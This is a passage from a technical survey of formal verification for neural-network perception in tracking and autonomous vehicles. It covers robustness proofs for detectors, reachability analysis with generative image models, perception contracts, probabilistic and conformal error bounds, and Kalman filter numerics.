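| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast, 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one grey level. The network also outputs only one box. Cohen and colleagues leave detectors such as YOLO, and the step that removes duplicate boxes, to future work.

Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) examined a much larger network in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. Boeing built the network to locate 16 points on a runway, from which a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation during landing. It has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters, and its input is a grey image of 112 by 112 pixels. Kouvaros and colleagues required all 16 points to stay at exactly the same pixels, and allowed three hours for each of 20 randomly chosen images.

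| Permitted change | Robust | Not robust | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness, ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness, ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise of 0.00000001 per pixel | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise of 0.001 per pixel | 0 | 8 | 12 |

A uniform change in brightness has only one adjustable number, whereas noise has one for each of 12,544 pixels, which may explain why VENUS could certify much larger changes in brightness. The proofs cover the key points but not how far a misplaced point would shift the calculated position. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) does limit the error in the final pose. In one of its tests, which allowed every mixture of a set of images, the verifier confirmed 93.5% of cases and took 314 seconds on average.

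*Detection as Regression* (2020) uses a worst-case box to certify detectors, and *COMMIT* (2024) derives overlap bounds for three-dimensional boxes in systems that combine several sensors. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites a method by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff that bounds the camera pose estimated from an image.

For the aerial tracker, a comparable proof would bound how far a detection can move. If that bound were 3 pixels, the filter's position estimate would move by less than 4 pixels under the conditions given earlier.

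### No formula for a vehicle

All these proofs start from particular images. An engineer would like to know whether the network detects every vehicle, but nobody can express "this image contains a vehicle" as a condition on pixels. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the network's error rate in operation as

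$$G=\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x)\ne f(x)\}\;O_p(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct label, $O_p(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ occurs in use, and the bold 1 equals one when the network is wrong and zero otherwise. Engineers only know $f$ for images that someone has labelled. Verifiers therefore check that the label stays the same around some of those images and leave all the others unexamined. Liu gives the example that a proof about sampled pictures of pandas does not cover all pictures of pandas.

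Stability around a labelled image isn't always desirable either. The faint car is 12 grey levels brighter than the road across 100 pixels. Darkening those pixels by 12 levels erases the car, so the correct label becomes "no vehicle", yet the Euclidean size of the change is only 0.47 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A proof that the network still reports a vehicle after every change of up to 0.5 would therefore reveal a fault in the network.

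Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried to learn the missing description. They studied an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next point for a car to drive to. To express "the road bends right", they trained a second network to recognise such images from the values in one of the first network's last layers. A verifier then only had to analyse the remaining layers to check whether the second network could output "bends right" while the first directed the car left.

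They also restricted the verifier to the range of internal values seen in the training data, which came from one stretch of a German motorway. The proof therefore holds only within that range, and a monitor in the car has to warn when a value leaves it. With this restriction, they proved that the network's steering suggestion is never far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it is never straight ahead. For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer held that information.

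Even a successful proof does not cover images in which the second network fails to recognise a bend. The problem is worse for the aerial tracker, because a network that recognises windows containing vehicles would do the same job as the classifier, and a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

Wei Huang and Xiaowei Huang, who both worked on the tracker, are also among Bensalem's co-authors. Their paper takes a sceptical view of verification before deployment. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is unpredictable, and they think failures in neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to assume that a network has none. They propose a monitor that compares each new input with groups of earlier correct and incorrect decisions, and a statistical guarantee of the form

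$$P(\text{error rate}\le\epsilon) > 1-\delta$$

Part of the derivation remains future work. In a simple case, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent samples with no errors to claim an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence (author's arithmetic). The samples must also resemble the inputs the tracker receives in use. Attackers choose inputs because they are unusual, so this kind of guarantee is better suited to the effects of weather than to tampering.

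### What local guarantees are still good for

A proof that covers only a few images can still show an engineer where a system is weak. Cohen and colleagues followed one landing approach and allowed a brightness change of 0.002, about half a grey level. The guaranteed overlap fell to 34% in a frame where the aircraft was still far from the runway. They suggest adding a safety net or retraining the network, and ask at what distance a detector should have to be stable. The tracker's search is similarly useful when it finds a frame in which hiding one detection is enough to lose the vehicle.

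Local guarantees can also rank designs, but only if the comparison is fair. In Cohen's results, the same network on the same images scored 25% or 97% depending on how the verifier calculated the overlap. A difference between two networks could therefore come from the verifier, unless the verifier finds actual counterexamples. Small samples also make a ranking less certain. Even if all 20 randomly chosen images pass, the true share of failures could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (author's arithmetic).

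A ranking may also reverse under a different attack. Joint filters do better than a single filter when the attacker can only hide vehicles. But an attacker who can add false vehicles might place one near the target, and the false vehicle's filter could then be matched to the target's real detection instead of the target's own filter.

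## What changes when the estimate also steers a vehicle?

The aerial tracker's video is fixed in advance, but a vehicle that steers by its own estimate changes what its camera films next. The verifier therefore needs a model of the images the camera could record from each position. Positions also vary continuously, so the verifier can't list the possible tracks one by one.

### Following a whole set of positions

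Reachability analysis computes with sets of states instead of single tracks. It starts from all the permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later, then does the same from that set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the steps computed. The exact sets soon take on complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. An enclosure usually contains some states that the vehicle can't reach, and the next step starts from those states too.

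A small invented example shows how quickly this can go wrong (all its figures are the author's). A vehicle is $p$ metres from the centreline. Its network estimates $p$ with an error $v$ of at most 0.1 metres, and at each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset:

$$p' = p - 0.5\,(p+v) = 0.5\,p - 0.5\,v$$

The vehicle's offset from the line halves at each step, apart from an error of up to 5 centimetres. Suppose the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the line. A crude verifier computes separate ranges for the position (−1 to 1 metres) and the estimate (−1.1 to 1.1 metres). It then combines the largest position with the lowest estimate and gets a next offset of 1.55 metres. That combination is impossible, because a vehicle 1 metre to the right gets an estimate of at least 0.9 metres to the right. The verifier still uses 1.55 metres as the largest offset when it starts the next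 step.

| Step | True maximum offset (m) | One range for all positions | Ten cells of 20 cm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.38 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 3.61 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 5.47 | 0.45 |

The last column applies the same crude calculation to ten separate cells. The position hardly varies within a cell, so the impossible combinations raise the bound less. The bound still stops falling at 0.45 metres, while the true maximum continues towards 0.10. Using smaller cells or keeping the algebraic link between position and estimate over several steps would lower the bound further, but both take more computing time.

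### A racing car with a formula for its sensor

For some sensors, a formula gives the measurement at each position. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used such a formula for a small racing car that drives through corridors with right-angled turns. The car carries a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays, and because the walls are straight, trigonometry gives the length of each ray. A neural network turns those lengths directly into steering commands. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take one turn.

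Rays are awkward for a verifier. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. Uncertainty about the car's heading also has a larger effect on the length of a ray that runs nearly parallel to a wall. If the wall is 1 metre away, a ray is 3.86 metres long at 75 degrees to the perpendicular and 4.13 metres long at 76 degrees (author's arithmetic).

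Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting range into pieces 2 to 5 millimetres wide, and the verification tool Verisig then finished for 10 of the 12 networks with 21 rays. With 41 rays, it finished for the smaller of two networks, except on 2 of the 100 pieces, where it ran for 24 hours without an answer. With 61 rays, it finished for neither network. The car's LiDAR produces up to 1,081 rays, so verification with a full scan was far from feasible in 2020.

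Ivanov and colleagues also drove the real car with these networks. Even after they covered the reflective surfaces in the corridor, only about 90% of the runs were safe. Some rays still bounced off a surface and returned a wrong distance, whereas in the proofs they had assumed that every ray returns the distance given by the formula.

### Joining an image generator to the controller

Such a formula is much harder to write for a camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) combines geometric transformations into a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound. But geometry alone doesn't describe skid marks or changes in light, and other researchers train a network to produce the images instead.

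Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for an aircraft that taxis down a runway using a wing-mounted camera. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two "latent" numbers that represent other differences between images from the same position, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. The training set was 10,000 flight-simulator images covering 200 metres of one runway.

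Katz and colleagues then connected the generator's output to the input of the perception network. The combined network takes four numbers and returns an estimate of the aircraft's position and heading. A fixed formula computes the steering angle from that estimate. The 128 pixels between the two networks are internal values, and an ordinary network verifier can bound the steering angle for a whole cell of positions and headings at once.

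They divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angle $\phi$ that any generated image could cause, and from these a box that contains the aircraft one time step later. Its upper limits are

$$p' \le p_{\max} + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_{\max}, \qquad \theta' \le \theta_{\max} + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi_{\max}$$

where $p$ is the distance from the centreline, $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ is the speed of 5 metres per second and $L$ is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels. The lower limits have the same form. Every cell that the box overlaps counts as reachable. The formula combines the largest heading with the largest steering angle, although the controller normally steers back when the heading is large, so it has the same weakness as the crude verifier in the example. The small cells keep the effect in check.

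The aircraft could start anywhere on the runway up to 10 metres from the centreline, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The reachable set shrank for 16 seconds, then stopped changing in a small region around the centreline. Because every step from that set leads back into it, the aircraft can't leave it at any later time. Katz and colleagues also found cells near the runway's edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, from which it might leave the runway. The method can't distinguish real departures from those introduced by the enclosures.

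The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the researchers had reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 and replaced the original generator with a smaller imitation to keep the problem manageable. They also excluded the outer part of the latent range because the images there contained artefacts.

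To measure how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This exposed a bad candidate generator that seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes. A proof using it would have held only for an aircraft that never sees a dash. The measure can't reveal conditions that are also missing from the training images. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, but these conditions matter. When Fremont and colleagues redesigned a taxiing network with VerifAI, they found that an afternoon shadow was one cause of its failures.

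### Image models since then

In a later benchmark, a car must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the possible states are divided into 10,000 cells. A neural network estimates the distance using a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows the results of two methods. A cell is failing if simulation found at least one starting state in it that ends badly.

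| Image model | Method | Proved safe | Failing | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grey images, adversarial generator | *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, adversarial generator | *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
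| Colour images, world model | *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

With the grey images, the newer method proved 3,867 more cells safe than the older one. Forward analysis, which follows the reachable set from the start, settled 2,208 of these, and refining the enclosures settled another 551. Backward analysis, which starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them, settled 1,105 (author's arithmetic), as well as all the cells that the older method had already proved safe. If the forward set at some intermediate step contains none of those earlier states, the cell is safe, and neither calculation has to cover the whole period. Unrolling several steps at once, which should preserve the links that boxes lose, settled only three, and the researchers don't yet know why. Nearly all the computing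 time, about 1,030 hours, went to cells that the older method had left undecided.

The world model in the last row is an image generator whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as lighting. An engineer can therefore say which conditions a proof covers, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for an adversarial generator's latent number has no measurable meaning. The world model also reproduces unseen frames better than the benchmark's own colour generator, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.49 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers had to replace the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

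A grey image of this size holds 1,024 numbers, nearly as many as a full LiDAR scan. The verifier can handle it because distance and a few latent numbers determine all 1,024. But the proofs depend on the generator. The images come from a driving simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a camera.

### How wrong may the network be?

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) use no image model in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They compute how large the perception error may be at each position before the controller makes matters worse, and this limit serves as a contract between the network and the rest of the system. They then measure how often the network stays within the limit.

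Their main case is a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. A network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The contract divides the car's positions and headings into regions. If the true values are $z^*$, the network's output $z$ in region $i$ must satisfy

$$\|z-(A_i z^*+b_i)\|\le r_i$$

Linear regression on the network's actual outputs gives $A_i$ and $b_i$, so the centre of the permitted set accounts for any systematic bias. An optimiser then makes the radius $r_i$ as large as possible without admitting outputs that would violate the safety requirement. Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. The program checker CBMC confirmed that the controller's code meets this requirement whenever the network's outputs satisfy the contract.

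In the centreline example, the same requirement is that the estimate be wrong by no more than the true offset, so that the vehicle never ends up farther from the line (author's calculation). The network may be wrong by 1 metre when the vehicle is 1 metre from the line and by 10 centimetres when it is 10 centimetres away, but it must be exact when the vehicle is on the line.

Hsieh and colleagues found this pattern in their results. With the finest division, into 160 regions, more than 90% of the network's outputs met the contract in several regions, but very few did where the car was already well placed. They consider this a minor problem because the car is in the middle of its lane and pointing the right way. A looser requirement would probably work better there. In the example, requiring only that the vehicle stay within 20 centimetres of the line would permit errors of up to 20 centimetres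 throughout that band.

The proof holds as long as every output satisfies the contract, but there is no proof that the network will always do this. If each output has an independent 90% chance of satisfying the contract, ten in a row will do so only 35% of the time (author's arithmetic). A single violation needn't cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the measured percentage as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and conditions evenly and a real car would not encounter them evenly.

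### Replacing the camera with probabilities

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and calculate the consequences. They used 11,108 labelled images to count how often Boeing's TaxiNet network gives each answer for each true state. For one of the three heading classes, it was right on 1,017 of 1,972 images (51.6%) and gave the same wrong answer on another 37.7%.

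These frequencies replace both the camera and the network. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. PRISM, a tool for checking such models, then computes the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees. The size of the network does not affect this calculation. Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals, because the frequencies come from a limited number of images.

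They assume that the images are an independent, representative sample and that conditions stay the same. The chain also draws the network's answer independently at each step, which may be the weaker assumption. In the class with 51.6% accuracy, five wrong answers in a row would then have a probability of only 2.7% (author's calculation). But if the errors come from a misleading stretch of taxiway, the network may give the same wrong answer for as long as the aircraft is there. The aircraft would then be much more likely to leave the taxiway, even though the frequencies would be identical.

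The same difficulty affects a proposed safeguard, in which the system checks the network's internal values for each image and takes another picture if the check rejects it. The check accepts 82.1% of the images. If rejections were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.6%, but it is probably higher because pictures taken moments apart from the same spot look much alike.

Later work addresses part of this problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table of probabilities for each environmental condition, so that a run in poor light can have a higher error rate throughout. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a stage that tests the resulting guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate.

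### Error bounds from whole runs

Conformal prediction avoids the assumption of independence between steps by treating each complete run as one observation. Suppose an engineer records $N$ runs and notes the largest perception error in each. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$. The engineer sorts the recorded values and takes the one in position

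$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the largest error in a new run does not exceed a bound computed from the largest error in each earlier run. For $\alpha=5\%$ and 1,500 earlier runs, the bound is the 1,426th smallest of those 1,500 errors. This guarantee holds however the errors within a run depend on one another.

A single error bound for the whole run can be far too wide, because it has to cover the worst moment. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) computes a separate bound for each region of the state space and divides the permitted 5% chance of a bound failing among the regions. Reachability analysis then proceeds as usual, using the bound for whichever region the vehicle may be in. If all the bounds hold, the vehicle stays inside the computed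 sets, so the sets contain the entire run with a probability of at least 95%.

The first test was on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a blurred picture. Of 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, 500 served to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, against 5.51 for the best version of a rival method that sets a bound for each time step. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that straddles a boundary between regions has to be followed separately on each side. With only two regions, the total width was 9.85, much worse than the rival method's.

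Their second test uses the racing car again. Its LiDAR still has only 21 rays, but the verifier no longer has to model them. A network estimates the car's position relative to a planned path, and a particle filter refines the estimate. The filter keeps many guesses (here 2,000), moves each one according to the motion model and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements. Geng and colleagues measured the error of the network and the filter together. Using nine regions and about 210 hours of computing, they showed at the 95% level that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls. The rival method reached just under 20 centimetres.

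This result holds only if the recorded runs use the same controller as the new run, because a different controller would take the car to different places and so change the errors. It also assumes that the new run resembles the recorded ones, which is false if an attacker chooses when to attack.

One run in twenty may fall outside the sets, and the proof does not limit what happens in those runs. Reducing that share to one in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 recorded runs, or at least 69,999 if seven regions split that allowance equally (author's arithmetic).

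### What a Kalman filter adds

A Kalman filter makes the estimate depend on earlier images as well as the current one, so the same position can produce different estimates depending on how the aircraft got there. This undermines a table of probabilities such as the one for TaxiNet. For a similar reason, a contract that depends only on the current position would need wider limits. The calculations from here on are the author's, and those about the tracker use its published settings.

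For a simple enough system, the steering itself does no harm to the filter. Suppose the vehicle's state $x$ and the filter's prediction both include the steering command $u$:

$$x_{k+1}=Fx_k+Bu_k,\qquad \hat{s}_{k+1}=Fs_k+Bu_k$$

Subtracting the predicted state from the true state removes $u$, because the command moves both by the same amount. The estimation error therefore doesn't depend on the steering, and control engineers rely on this when they design the filter and the controller separately. With a camera, however, the measurement error depends on the vehicle's position, which depends on the steering. The errors then affect one another again, so the verifier has to treat the filter and the controller together.

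The order of the errors matters too. The table shows how the aerial tracker's filter passes on errors in the detected positions once a track is established. It leaves out errors caused by the vehicle's changes of speed.

| Errors in the detected positions | Error in the filter's position estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame, typical size 1 pixel | typical size 0.76 pixels |
| The same error of 1 pixel in every frame | 1 pixel |
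| Worst possible sequence, each at most 1 pixel | 1.24 pixels |

In normal use, the filter reduces random errors by about a quarter, but adding it would raise the proven error bound by 24%. The bound rises because a verifier given only a limit on the error in each frame must cover the worst possible sequence of errors. Proving that the filter reduces error would require information about how errors follow one another. The image models described above don't provide this information, because their latent numbers can change freely from frame to frame. Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the error after the filter, but then any change to the filter's settings requires new bounds.

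The filter also enlarges the state. In the aerial model, a state consists of the filter's estimate and covariance, since the recording fixes where the vehicles are. A model of a controlled vehicle must also include the vehicle's true state. For the taxiing aircraft, that makes seven values: two true, two estimated and three distinct numbers in the covariance matrix. With 128 divisions for each, the number of cells would rise from 16,384 to about 560 trillion.

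Much of this growth is avoidable if the filter is linear and gets a measurement in every frame. The covariance then follows a fixed sequence that the verifier can compute in advance, leaving about 268 million cells. This does not work with a gate, because whether the filter accepts a detection depends on the image, and a skipped update changes the covariance. Over 20 frames, there are about a million possible sequences of accepted and missing measurements.

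### Checking the filter itself

Some properties of the filter can be proved without a model of the images, because the covariance depends only on which updates took place. If an established track in the aerial tracker never goes more than two frames in a row without a detection, its gate stays below 36 pixels, however the misses are distributed. Such a proof limits how far an accepted wrong detection can be from the predicted position. It doesn't show that the target is inside the gate, because that depends on whether the noise settings suit the real vehicle.

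A program can give wrong results even when its equations are correct, because computers round numbers. For example, a filter that estimates a single fixed position might start with a variance of 100,000,000, to express that the position is almost unknown, and use a measurement variance of 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of the two is still 100,000,000, so the computed gain is exactly 1. The formula $(1-K)\hat{P}$ then gives a new variance of 0, when the correct value is almost 1. If the model has no process noise, the gain is 0 from then on, and later measurements do not change the estimate. A vehicle steering by this estimate would never correct the error in its first measurement.

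Writing the same update as $\hat{P}R/(\hat{P}+R)$ gives 1, even with rounding. In filters with several state variables, rounding can also produce a negative variance, which makes the gate meaningless. A verifier can rule out such failures by bounding the variances that can occur. In the aerial tracker, the innovation variance starts at about 1,328 and the measurement variance is 25, so 32-bit arithmetic has more than enough precision.
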